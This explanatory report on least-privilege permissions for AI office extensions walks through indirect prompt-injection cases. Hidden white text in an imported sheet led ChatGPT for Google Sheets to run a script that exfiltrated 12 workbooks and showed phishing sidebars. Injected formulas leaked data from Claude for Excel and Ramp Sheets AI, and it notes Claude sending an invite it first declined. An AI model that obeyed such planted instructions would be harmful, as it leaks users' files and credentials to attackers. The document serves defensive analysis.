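# Least-privilege permissions for AI extensions in office suites

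## What is an AI extension allowed to do, and what does least privilege mean?

An AI extension is software that adds a language model to an office application such as a spreadsheet, document editor or mailbox. Google calls these extensions add-ons, and Microsoft calls them add-ins. The user types a request in ordinary language, usually in a sidebar, and the extension reads the open file, answers questions about it or edits it. It needs permission to open the user's files and sometimes to access their mail or other accounts. The extent of that permission matters because much of what the extension reads, such as a supplier's price list, a shared workbook or an email from a stranger, comes from other people. That text can contain instructions that the language model may follow.

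Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. It dates from the 1970s and is the usual starting point for deciding what an AI extension should be able to access.

### Extensions, built-in assistants and connectors

The makers of the large office suites now ship their own AI assistants, and outside companies offer others that run alongside them. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, a guide from PromptArmor, a company that studies the security of AI products, includes Microsoft Copilot in Excel and Google Gemini in Sheets, as well as Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets from outside companies. All four do similar work but get their permissions in different ways.

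Claude for Excel and the ChatGPT extension come from outside the office suite, so someone has to install them and give them access. According to Microsoft's *Office Add-ins platform overview*, a Microsoft add-in consists of a web application, which runs on the developer's server and appears in a pane inside Excel or Word, and a package containing a manifest. The manifest is a file that states, among other things, what level of permission the add-in requires. According to Google's *Add-on types*, developers must instead use Apps Script, Google's own platform for small programs, to build add-ons that extend a single editor such as Sheets.

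A built-in assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, comes from the maker of the suite. Copilot adds material from the organisation's files and messages to the user's prompt, sends it all to a language model and returns the reply. Microsoft states that Copilot accesses only data that the user already has the right to open. That limit can be loose in a large company, where a long-serving employee may have the right to open thousands of files unrelated to the request.

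A connector lets an assistant access another service, such as a mailbox or a file store, on the user's behalf. OpenAI calls connectors "apps". According to its help page for the extension, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, apps from a user's ChatGPT account can also be available in the spreadsheet sidebar, subject to the administrator's settings and the user's rights in the other service. If someone linked a file store to ask ChatGPT about it, the assistant may also be able to access that store while they edit a budget.

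Connectors enlarge the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or get something out of it. OpenAI asks the developers of some apps to label the functions they offer in spreadsheets as read-only and non-destructive, and functions without a label may not appear there. This protects the mailbox or file store from unwanted changes, but it does less about incoming text, because reading a mailbox is enough to put a stranger's words in front of the model.

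### One request, from the sidebar to the cell

Suppose a user imports a supplier's price list into a new tab of their budget workbook, then types "add these figures to my budget" into the sidebar.

The extension first assembles the material for the model. OpenAI's extension processes the prompt, any attachments and "relevant spreadsheet context", which in this case would include the supplier's tab. The stranger's words therefore reach the model together with the user's request.

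The model then chooses an action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes assistants of this type as models that repeatedly call tools in a loop. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers the model, such as reading a range of cells or writing values into one. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. For the budget, the model might call tools to read the supplier's tab, then to read the budget's layout, and then to write to a dozen cells, in a sequence that no programmer set in advance.

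Finally, the office suite checks permission before it changes anything. The extension acts with the user's permissions, and Google describes the identity under which an add-on's script runs as the "user at the keyboard". If that user has the right to edit the budget and has authorised the extension to edit spreadsheets, the edit goes through. The suite checks who is asking and what they may do, but not where the idea for the edit came from, so a change that began with a line in the supplier's tab passes as easily as one the user wanted. Some extensions add an approval step, which asks the user to allow an action before the assistant carries it out, so the user at least has a chance to notice something odd.

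### Grants, scopes and tokens

Users commonly lend permission to an application through a standard called OAuth. Without it, an outside application that needs someone's files has to ask for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes the password and all the data it protects.

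Hardt's example of the alternative is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in and approves the request at a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password. The server issues the printing service a token, a string of characters that represents a particular kind of access for a set period. The service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos. The arrangement is much the same when an AI extension replaces the printing service and a store of spreadsheets replaces the photo site.

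Her approval is an OAuth grant. In an organisation, an administrator can often give one on behalf of the staff. Each named permission in the grant is called a scope. One scope might let an application view a user's spreadsheets, and another might let it change them as well. Tokens are worth stealing because usually anyone who holds one can use the granted scopes without a password. Access tokens expire, but the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new ones. A grant can therefore keep working long after the task that prompted it, until it lapses or the user revokes it in the account settings.

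Users see these permissions on a consent screen. Google describes each scope in plain language, so a request for read-only access to spreadsheets appears as "View your Google Spreadsheets". When Google (2025) announced a new consent screen for scripts, it acknowledged that users previously had to authorise every scope a script requested or go without the script. Users can now choose individual scopes, for example by granting access to their calendar but not their mailbox. Both versions of the screen list kinds of data and kinds of action, not the specific task, because users give consent at installation, before they have a task. A user who later wants help with one budget has therefore already agreed to give the extension access to spreadsheets in general.

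### What a script is

A script is a small program that automates work in an office suite. In Excel, users can record a series of actions as a script, write one as code, or have AI draft one for them to review. According to Microsoft, scripts can also do things that Excel's menus do not directly offer, such as repeating a step or acting only if a condition holds.

A privileged script is code that runs inside an office suite with permissions the user has granted, and how far it can reach depends on the system it runs in. According to Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros*, Excel's older VBA macros have the same security clearance as Excel itself, which gives them full access to the user's desktop. The newer Office Scripts can access only the workbook. They also receive none of the signed-in user's tokens, so they cannot use those tokens to call outside services in the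 user's name. According to Google, Apps Script runs on Google's servers and has built-in links to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the scopes the user has authorised determine which of these a script can use.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial written when many people commonly shared one computer. One of their eight principles for designing protection is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

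Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is worth following even for well-made programs that aren't malicious. They added that fewer privileges mean fewer interactions between privileged programs, which makes unintended uses less likely. They also noted that there are fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They gave the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example.

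Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines confinement, which is what a spreadsheet user would want from an outside extension. Confinement means letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The failure of confinement is now called exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone who is not entitled to it.

Least privilege is hard to apply to AI extensions because the job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a conventional phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an outsider can check the list against the code. An assistant has only the user's latest request to go by. In their example, an assistant asked to comment on one numbered issue in a software project needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in the project.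 If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the assistant needs a different set of permissions. "Add these figures to my budget" requires reading one tab and writing some cells in another. Permissions granted at installation have to cover every request the user might make, so they will be too broad for nearly any single request.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, but a program can also end up using its authority for the wrong party. Hardy describes this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) through what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

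Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

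According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for each file. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Hardy also observes that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Similarly, an assistant that is harmless while it only answers questions about a sheet may become dangerous when it gains permission to send mail, even though nobody has changed the model.

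A licence limited to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but the confusion would have remained because a user could still have directed the debugging output at the statistics file. Hardy warns that any other solution must protect that file too. His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access to the object it names. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use that ticket for the debugging output and a separate one for its statistics. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the output there.

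### Instructions hidden in data

The remedy works because a compiler's programmers know which file name comes from the user and which is their own. Programmers have no such certainty with a language model. Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

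SQL injection is an earlier mix-up of this kind, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Developers can reliably prevent it because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly constructed query guarantees that the engine will never treat the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It takes in one sequence of text fragments (also called tokens, but unrelated to OAuth tokens) and predicts the next fragment. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside content as data, or try to detect attacks. David C grants that such measures can make an attack harder, but he thinks it quite possible that none will ever solve the problem completely, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

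A further complication, Christodorescu and colleagues point out, is that an assistant often should act on what it reads. A note in the supplier's tab that the prices exclude tax should change how the assistant adds them up, but the assistant should not obey a note directing it to copy the workbook to an outside address. In their view, the difference depends on where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task, and current systems have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

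An assistant that reads strangers' text while holding its user's authority is, then, a potential confused deputy. The supplier cannot open the user's files, but the extension can. David C equates the possible harm with what could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, which is a practical way to judge any permission before granting it. An extension that can only edit the budget could at worst falsify or ruin it, while one that can open every spreadsheet in the account and send data out could leak them all to a stranger. Least privilege reduces what an attacker gains by misleading the model, though it does not make the model harder to mislead. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated something close to the wider loss in May 2026. In its *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, hidden instructions led the extension to run a script with the permissions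 its user had granted.

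## What happened when ChatGPT for Google Sheets could run scripts?

Android Authority's *Tired of creating and editing spreadsheets?* (2026) covered the launch of ChatGPT for Google Sheets on 6 May, and PromptArmor reported a flaw in the extension to OpenAI two days later. On the Google Workspace Marketplace, Google's store for add-ons, OpenAI described an assistant that could build and edit spreadsheets, answer questions about them and import material from connected services such as Gmail, but did not mention scripts. PromptArmor found that the model could run scripts with the permissions the user had granted to the extension, and that hidden text in one imported sheet was enough to make it do so.

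### One request, 12 workbooks

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user imported an outside data set for a financial model (a workbook that projects a company's income and costs). The imported sheet contained instructions in white text. A person would probably not notice them, but ChatGPT read them along with the visible figures. The user then asked ChatGPT to help integrate the new data.

The hidden instructions led ChatGPT to run a script that the attacker controlled. The script copied the financial model and sent it to the attacker's server, and PromptArmor's screenshot of the logs shows it arriving. The script also found a link to a budgeting spreadsheet in the copied data and took that spreadsheet too. It kept following links in this way until it had 12 workbooks.

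The attacker, who wrote the data set, needed no password or access to the user's account. The attacker had no right to open any of the 12 workbooks but, as in Hardy's story, used a program that had that right.

PromptArmor says the attack could come from any untrusted source, including a connector, not just an imported sheet. OpenAI says the extension can also search the web for information to put in a workbook, which brings in more text that the user did not write.

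Researchers did all of this in a demonstration. PromptArmor names no real victim, and OpenAI's later reply referred only to potential attacks. PromptArmor also gives no success rate. Language models' responses can vary from one run to the next, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible in May 2026 but not how often it would have worked.

One reader of the report argued that the user, not the model, was being manipulated, because in PromptArmor's example the user asked ChatGPT to follow a step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. The argument has some merit, since a model told to follow a sheet's instructions has less reason to treat the sheet's text as mere data. But many templates come with instructions, and it is normal to ask for help with them. Nor does asking for help with a visible workflow imply consent to send files to a stranger.

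### Why the approval setting and the stop button did not help

The extension had a setting called "Apply edits automatically", which determined when ChatGPT needed the user's approval before completing an action. PromptArmor found that the attack worked without any approval step even when this setting was turned off.

PromptArmor does not explain the cause. It seems that the extension asked for approval when the model edited cells with its ordinary tools, but not when a script did. The setting's name suggests only a partial explanation. The setting covered edits, and copying a workbook to an outside server changes no cells, but PromptArmor also lists attacker-controlled edits among the attack's effects. Someone who had switched off automatic edits could reasonably have believed, wrongly, that nothing would happen to their files without their agreement.

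In its guide to AI in spreadsheets, PromptArmor reports that ChatGPT's extension asked users to approve edits once per session, and that this approval covered later edits too. So even if the extension had counted the script as an edit, a user who had approved a harmless change earlier in the session might not have seen another prompt.

Clicking the stop button in the sidebar did not end a script that had already started. This is probably because the model only chooses actions, and other software carries them out. Stopping the model prevents it from choosing further actions, but a script that is already running no longer depends on the model. It does not depend on the sidebar either, because Apps Script code runs on Google's servers.

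This mattered in the demonstration because the script found the links and copied the workbooks without going back to the model for each decision. A user who pressed stop right after the first workbook was copied would not have prevented the other 11 from being copied.

### The fake sidebar and the fake login window

Such scripts could also change what the user saw. PromptArmor demonstrated two versions of a phishing attack, in which an attacker imitates something the victim trusts to get information or access.

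In one version, a sidebar controlled by the attacker covered the real ChatGPT sidebar. It could edit the sheet just as the extension could, so a user might well get the result they asked for and have no reason to suspect anything. The attacker could collect everything the user typed. They could also supply a chatbot that worked against the user's interests, or ask for the user's OpenAI login details.

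PromptArmor also warns that an attacker could use the false sidebar to persuade the user to "reconnect" their connectors. This could give the attacker access to services unrelated to spreadsheets. The request would look routine, since the real extension also has connectors and people are used to prompts to sign in again.

The other version was a pop-up window showing the attacker's website, which asked the user for login details. It was cruder than the sidebar, but it appeared inside Google Sheets, where people do not expect to see a stranger's web page.

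These effects could outlast the script. The copying of 12 workbooks, though serious, stops when the script ends, whereas a stolen password generally works until its owner notices the theft and changes it. According to PromptArmor, one hidden instruction and one ordinary request could trigger the workbook theft, the false sidebar, the pop-up and the unwanted edits all at once.

### The disclosure and OpenAI's reply

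PromptArmor emailed its findings to OpenAI on 8 May 2026. It received an automated reply the same day about the intended channel for such reports, and confirmed that it preferred email. It followed up on 12 and 18 May but heard nothing more. It made the findings public on 27 May, according to its timeline.

PromptArmor said it published its findings because users could not judge the risk from what OpenAI had told them. OpenAI's documentation covered the extension's functional limits and data handling, but did not explain that the model could run privileged scripts or that hidden instructions might manipulate it.

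After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team wrote in a public discussion of the report that the company had missed it in its disclosure process. The team member said OpenAI had now removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, which it expected to eliminate the risk to users of the extension. The company was also looking at how the feature interacted with Google Sheets and re-evaluating its approach to sandboxing, which means running code in an isolated environment where it can reach only what it has been given. It promised to review similar functions in its other products.

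In its reply, the company did not dispute any of the findings. It disabled the feature within days of the report, so it presumably took the report seriously. Together, these are reasonably good confirmation that the attack worked, even though the account of it comes from one security firm.

OpenAI applied least privilege by removing the extension's ability to run scripts, which had made hidden instructions so damaging. It could instead have tried to train the model to ignore those instructions, or added another approval step. The extension could still do most of what OpenAI advertises, such as building budgets and repairing formulas. But the fix did not remove the underlying weakness. Imported sheets can still contain hidden text that the model reads, and the model can still edit cells.

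Little is public about the promised reviews. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page for the extension gave no results from the sandboxing work and did not mention Apps Script or prompt injection. Its limitations section warned that the assistant could not access ChatGPT's memory, that macros might not work fully and that outputs might be wrong. The page also advised users to duplicate important files before starting. This is a sensible protection against bad edits but not against theft, since a duplicate in the same account could also be stolen.

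The same page described a newer way of working in Excel. Users can have Codex, an OpenAI coding agent in the ChatGPT desktop app, work on an open workbook through the ChatGPT extension, and Codex can use code and local files that the user provides. PromptArmor tested a different product, and nothing on the page suggests that this one has the same flaw. But OpenAI's promise to look at its other products was worth making, because its models could still combine code with spreadsheets after the Google Sheets extension stopped running scripts.

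### How many people had the extension

PromptArmor counted more than 185,000 downloads of ChatGPT for Google Sheets in less than a month. The extension's listing on the Google Workspace Marketplace showed over 228,000 installations in June and more than 3 million by November. Part of the growth probably came from wider availability. In April the extension was a beta for people with paid plans or accounts through an employer or school, while the listing that OpenAI updated on 31 May also included ChatGPT's free plan.

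The figure of 3 million is a poor measure of how many people were exposed to this attack, because most of those installations came after OpenAI said it had removed the script feature. The late May figure is closer, but installation alone did not expose a user, who also had to bring hostile text into a sheet and ask ChatGPT to work with it. The 3 million figure is a better measure of how many people a similar mistake could affect now.

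### The permissions on the listing do not explain the theft

The Marketplace listing does not support the conclusion that the extension had access to the user's whole Drive (Google's file store), although the loss of 12 workbooks might suggest it.

The Google Workspace Marketplace listings dated 22 April, before PromptArmor's report, and 31 May, after the disclosure, showed the same four permissions. They allowed ChatGPT to view and manage spreadsheets in which the application had been installed, display and run third-party web content in prompts and sidebars inside Google's applications, see the user's primary email address, and see the user's personal information, including anything they had made public.

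The phrase about spreadsheets "in which the application has been installed" seems to refer only to the open spreadsheet. Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons* gives the equivalent phrase for text documents as the description users see for a scope limited to the current document. The Sheets version of that scope lets an add-on work on the open spreadsheet but not on others in the user's Drive, so it doesn't suit an add-on that needs to read or change a spreadsheet that isn't open. The phrase is easy to misread because someone who installs an add-on once and then finds it in the menu of every spreadsheet might assume that it is installed in all of them.

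On that reading, the extension had permission to use only the open workbook, and the script should not have been able to open any other. But PromptArmor reports that the script took 12 workbooks.

The listed permissions also do not explain how the stolen data reached a server outside Google. According to Google's *URL Fetch Service*, a script needs a separate scope to use that service, which is the usual way to contact outside servers. No such permission appears on the listing. PromptArmor does not say how its script sent the data, so this does not prove that the listing omitted a scope.

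| Effect in the demonstration | Closest permission on the listing | Does the permission account for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the open workbook | Spreadsheets in which the application is installed | Yes |
| Copying further workbooks, 12 in all | Spreadsheets in which the application is installed | No, if this means the open file only |
| Sending data to an outside server | None specifically for outside requests | Unclear |
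| Showing a false sidebar and pop-up | Third-party web content in prompts and sidebars | Yes, on its face |

Neither PromptArmor's report nor OpenAI's reply explains how the script reached the other workbooks. PromptArmor says only that the script used permissions granted to the extension, without listing the scopes. The manifest of the version PromptArmor tested and the consent screen its test user accepted would help settle the question.

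The listing is also imperfect evidence. According to Google's *Configure OAuth*, developers enter one list of scopes for the consent screen, which Google uses to verify the application, and another for the Marketplace, which Google uses to authorise the application when someone installs it from the store. An Apps Script add-on also needs the scopes in its manifest to work properly. Google tells developers to make the lists match, but they may not have matched in this case.

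The Marketplace's list of scopes can legitimately differ from the list in an add-on's manifest. Google gives the example of an application that contains one add-on for Sheets and another for Docs. Each add-on's manifest lists only its own scopes, while the Marketplace lists the scopes for both. This would make the Marketplace list longer than the manifest's, but it would not explain a permission that the code used and the Marketplace list omitted.

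PromptArmor made its report on 8 May, between the two versions of the listing. Both versions show the same permissions, so a temporary change in between seems unlikely, but the listings cannot rule it out.

The script took workbooks that the published permissions, as ordinarily understood, did not cover, and nobody has publicly explained how. Permission for the whole Drive could explain it, but it has not been publicly confirmed that the extension had that permission.

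The Google Workspace Marketplace listing was a poor guide to the risk because it did not show whether the model could write and run scripts. It showed the same four permissions in April and in November, months after OpenAI said it had stopped the model from generating scripts. An administrator who read the list carefully in early May and looked up what the wording meant could reasonably have concluded that a hijacked assistant would have access to only one open workbook.

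## Why is running a script riskier than editing a cell?

OpenAI responded to the ChatGPT for Google Sheets report by removing scripts and leaving cell editing in place. Hidden instructions can reach the model either way, so the fix makes sense only if a misled model can do much more harm by running a script than by editing a cell.

When a model edits a cell, it normally uses a tool that the extension's developer wrote in advance to carry out one operation. If the list of such tools is short, a developer can work out the worst that each could do. A script can combine any of the operations its permissions allow, in any order, and nobody can check the combination until a person or model has written it.

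OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, similarly recommends that developers avoid open-ended tools where possible. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an application that needs to save a model's output to a file. A tool that runs any command on the computer could save the file, but the model could also use it to run any other command. A tool that only writes files does the same job with much less room for harm. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency, OWASP's name for this family of weaknesses, is third on the 2026 list. It was sixth in 2025.

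### What a script adds

The most obvious added risk is that a script can reach other files. A fixed tool that edits the open workbook cannot open another one, even if the extension's OAuth grant covers every spreadsheet in the account, because the developer has limited the tool to that workbook. A script that the model writes or fetches has no such limit and can use the whole grant.

A script can also contain a loop, so a single decision by the model can start thousands of operations. With fixed tools, the model requests one operation at a time, and the software that handles the requests can count them, slow them down or refuse them. OWASP recommends limiting the rate of actions, although it says this only reduces the damage.

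Outside connections matter most for data theft. If a developer gives the model no tool for contacting other servers, the model has no direct way to send data out. Google Apps Script allows many such requests, up to 20,000 a day per user on a consumer account and 100,000 on a Workspace account.

A script may also control part of the interface, as with the fake ChatGPT sidebar. A misled model that can only edit cells could still write a deceptive message into the sheet, but that is less convincing than a copy of the assistant that asks the user to sign in.

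Finally, a script can continue after the chat stops. Google ends each run after six minutes, so a script could keep running for several minutes after the user presses stop. Google also allows triggers, which start a script automatically at a set time or after some event. Triggered runs can total 90 minutes a day on consumer accounts and six hours on Workspace accounts. A script with permission to create a trigger could therefore run again after the user had closed the sidebar, though PromptArmor does not report that its script did this. According to Microsoft, a developer can also set an Office add-in to keep running when its pane is closed, but the developer wrote that code, and a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet does not rewrite it.

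### An invented example with 400 spreadsheets

In a hypothetical example, a budget assistant works for a finance employee who can open 400 spreadsheets. The employee has one workbook open, and a supplier's price list in one of its tabs contains hidden instructions.

In one version, the assistant has four fixed operations: reading a range, writing plain numbers or text, adding a tab and drawing a chart. These work only on the open workbook and don't contact outside servers. In the other version, the assistant can run a script that opens any of the 400 spreadsheets and contacts any address.

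| | Four fixed operations | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | 1 | 400 |
| Operations | 4 | Everything the permissions allow, in any combination |
| Outside destinations | 0 | Any address on the internet |

Even if the script could perform only the same four operations, a reviewer would have to consider 1,600 combinations of operation and file instead of four.

Fixed tools can also be combined, and a model that chooses among four operations ten times in a row has more than a million possible sequences. The reviewer does not need to examine them, because none of them affects anything outside the workbook or sends data out. A false figure in the budget can be serious if someone acts on it, but the company can usually restore an earlier version, whereas it cannot get back 400 spreadsheets that a script has sent to a stranger.

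Google's limits would not help much. One outside request for each of the 400 workbooks would use 2% of a consumer account's daily allowance. The six-minute limit is more of an obstacle because it leaves less than a second per workbook, so a single run might not get through them all.

The limit of four operations holds only if software enforces it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Office Add-ins* examined Anthropic's Claude add-ins for Microsoft Office. In Excel and PowerPoint, the model's standing instructions were that it could not send messages or connect to outside services, but the requests carrying those instructions also gave it access to any connectors the user had set up, such as Gmail and Slack. In PowerPoint, Claude declined to send a calendar invitation, then went ahead after one follow-up. Anthropic told Pluto that the instructions were product guidance, not a security control.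 If the invented budget assistant gained a connector that could send mail, it would have more than four operations and at least one destination, even if its instructions still restricted it to the workbook.

### Two leaks that needed no script

PromptArmor had already found two spreadsheet assistants that leaked data without running a script. In both cases the model inserted a formula. Some formulas fetch content from the web, and the request can carry data to whoever runs the server. A tool that can write any formula can therefore also send data out, even if its developer thinks of it as an editing tool.

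*CellShock* describes an attack on Claude for Excel that PromptArmor documented on 18 November 2025, when the tool was in private beta. A user copied industry growth statistics from an outside source into a workbook that held a confidential financial model, then asked Claude for a visual comparison. Hidden text in the statistics led Claude to insert a formula that sent a summary of the confidential figures to the attacker's server.

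Claude asked for approval, but the prompt read "Add visualization" and did not show the formula. The user had just asked for a visualization and had no reason to refuse. Excel's own warnings about outside connections did not appear because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. In some runs, Claude removed the evidence by accident. It checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated the delay as an error and put an ordinary chart over it.

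Anthropic's help page for the beta of *Claude for Excel* warned that hidden instructions could use formulas to pass sensitive information to attackers. After hearing from PromptArmor, Anthropic added a warning for content that can contact outside servers, which was in place when PromptArmor retested the public beta on 24 November. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, published later, describes it as a red warning that displays the full formula. This is an improvement because users can now see what they are approving. But in the November retest, the warning did not always appear, and an attacker could make part of a formula invisible in it. Anthropic had also introduced a new default model that resisted hidden instructions much better, but the attack still worked on the older model, which remained available.

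Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude for Excel*, tells people to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid things such as vendor files and data imports. This advice will be hard to follow because the page also suggests using Claude to pull line items from an invoice and to fit imported data to a standard format.

The other case involved Sheets AI, a web spreadsheet with a built-in model, made by the finance software company Ramp. The attack was nearly identical, except that Sheets AI inserted the formula without asking for approval. PromptArmor reported it on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice. Ramp replied on 14 March that the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. It later said it had fixed the problem on 16 March, but PromptArmor does not describe the fix.

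Removing scripts would not have prevented either leak, but both were smaller than the ChatGPT one. Each formula sent out figures from the workbook the assistant was already using, while the ChatGPT script took 12 workbooks. In the invented example, if the four-operation assistant could write any formula, it would still have access to only one file, but it could send data to any address a formula can contact, where before it could send data nowhere.

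A developer can keep formulas and still block those that could contact a server, because the tool receives each formula before writing it and ordinary software can check which functions it uses. The list of blocked functions needs care, since PromptArmor notes that several other kinds of Excel content can also make outside requests. Scripts are much harder to check this way because a program can fetch or assemble more code while it runs.

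### The precedent of office macros

A macro is a small program stored in an Office file. Criminals have widely used such files to spread malware since the 1990s, according to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*. Early macro viruses could start without any obvious action by the user. According to Vumetric's *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022), a macro with the same name as an Office menu option ran whenever the user clicked that option.

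Malicious macros were still a large problem in 2022. According to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022), the security company Expel found that attackers got in through macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files in 82% of the incidents it classed as pre-ransomware in the first quarter of that year. This figure overstates the role of macros because it includes the JavaScript files. Netskope, another security company, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

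Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would block macros in files from the internet by default. Ducklin, in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, welcomed the news as long overdue, and Sophos later put the delay at at least 20 years. The change reached preview users in April. Microsoft then paused it, brought it back, and began the general release on 27 July.

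Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how Office decides which macros to block. Windows attaches a marker, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. When a user opens a marked file, Office checks whether it is in a location the user or company has designated as trusted, whether a trusted publisher has signed its macros, and whether the administrator has set a policy. If none of these checks determines whether the macros can run, and the user has not already trusted the file, Office blocks them.

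Users used to see a banner with a button that enabled macros. The new banner lacks that button, so anyone who wants to run the macros must first change the file's properties. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told TechTarget in *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that the block would reduce the attack surface because experience shows that users click through warnings. Microsoft had stopped relying on each user to judge each file, but businesses that depend on macros could still run them. OpenAI's removal of scripts was a similar but blunter decision about defaults.

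The precedent is less useful for deciding what to block. A harmful macro is code, so Office can find it in a file and refuse to run it. Instructions to a language model are plain text that can appear in any cell. PromptArmor points out that anyone who can edit a workbook can add them at any time after it is created, and that controls such as the Mark of the Web and signed macros do not apply to them. Blocking all text from outside would make a spreadsheet assistant nearly useless.

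The Mark of the Web also applies to a file as a whole. In the Claude for Excel case, the workbook was the user's own and only the pasted statistics came from a stranger. Some files don't get the mark at all, including, according to Microsoft, those that arrive through the sync program for OneDrive, its file storage service. An AI extension therefore cannot rely on a file's origin to tell which text is safe, and its developer has more control over what the model can do after reading the text.

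### The case for scripts, and for running them elsewhere

Scripts became popular because they are useful. *Office Scripts v VBA*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says a VBA macro can do almost anything a person can do with a PC, including moving data between workbooks and controlling other programs. The finance employee in the invented example might have a good reason to want a total from all 400 spreadsheets every quarter. An assistant confined to the open workbook would make them open each one by hand, while a script could do the whole job in one run.

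*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) gives another reason for letting language models use code. They are good at producing text but weaker at mechanical calculation, so developers commonly let them write a program and read back the result. A fixed tool also does only what its developer foresaw, and users will always ask for something else.

Developers can narrow that gap by adding functions. The beta of Claude for Excel could not handle pivot tables, conditional formatting or data validation. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, also titled *Use Claude for Excel*, the add-in now supports all three but still does not support macros or VBA. Adding functions covers common requests, but it is slow, and some tasks are too unusual for anyone to build a tool for them.

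Much of the danger comes from a script's permissions rather than its code. Microsoft's Office Scripts, for example, receive none of the user's tokens, and ICAEW says the worst one can do by itself is change a single workbook. That may slightly understate the risk, because Microsoft says Office Scripts can call a limited set of web services, but they can still do far less than a VBA macro.

Python in Excel runs Python, a general programming language, in a sandbox on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel* says the code has no network access, no user token and no access to the user's computer or account. The code can read only the cells and data connections that its formula refers to. It can return values or images, but not formulas or macros, so it cannot produce the kind of formula that leaked data from Claude for Excel. Microsoft treats everything in the sandbox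 as malicious and destroys the sandbox after use.

The budget assistant could work similarly. A fixed tool would read the relevant cells and pass them to the sandbox, the model's code would do the calculation, and another fixed tool would write the resulting values into the workbook. The code could be as complex as the task required, but it could not open any file or contact any address. It could still return a false total if hidden instructions had misled the model. PromptArmor also warns that an attacker could manipulate AI-written Python in Excel to gather data for theft. The sandboxed code could not send that data to the attacker, but an assistant that could also write any formula could use one to do so.

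Developers sometimes give a sandbox network access, which can let data out even if the sandbox protects the computer. When Anthropic let Claude create files in September 2025, it gave the feature internet access and warned users that this might put their data at risk. Dataconomy's *Anthropic adds file creation to Claude AI with security warnings* (2025) describes how hidden instructions could lead Claude to read sensitive information through a connector and then send it out of the sandbox.

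Sandboxes can also fail. In August 2026 Lahav reported that a malicious document could let code escape Microsoft 365 Copilot's sandbox, which was supposed to be cut off from the network, and give an attacker access to the user's Microsoft 365 data. Isolation is therefore a good reason to let a model run code, but it doesn't justify leaving broad permissions within the model's reach. How much an assistant should be able to read is a separate decision, because some tool outside the sandbox still needs permission to open all 400 spreadsheets for the quarterly total.

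## Which permissions can an extension ask Google or Microsoft for?

An extension that adds a supplier's prices to a budget needs access to only one spreadsheet. Google and Microsoft both let developers request access that limited, but they divide up permissions differently. Google has separate scopes for the open file, for files the user picks and for every file in the account. Microsoft gives an add-in a level of access to the document it runs in, and controls access to the rest of the user's mail and files through a separate system, Microsoft Graph.

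### How a Google add-on gets its scopes

A Google add-on's manifest can list the scopes the add-on will request. If the developer leaves the list out, Apps Script scans the code for calls to Google's functions and determines which scopes those calls require. Google acknowledges that the scan sometimes picks permissive scopes, so an add-on may request more access than it needs.

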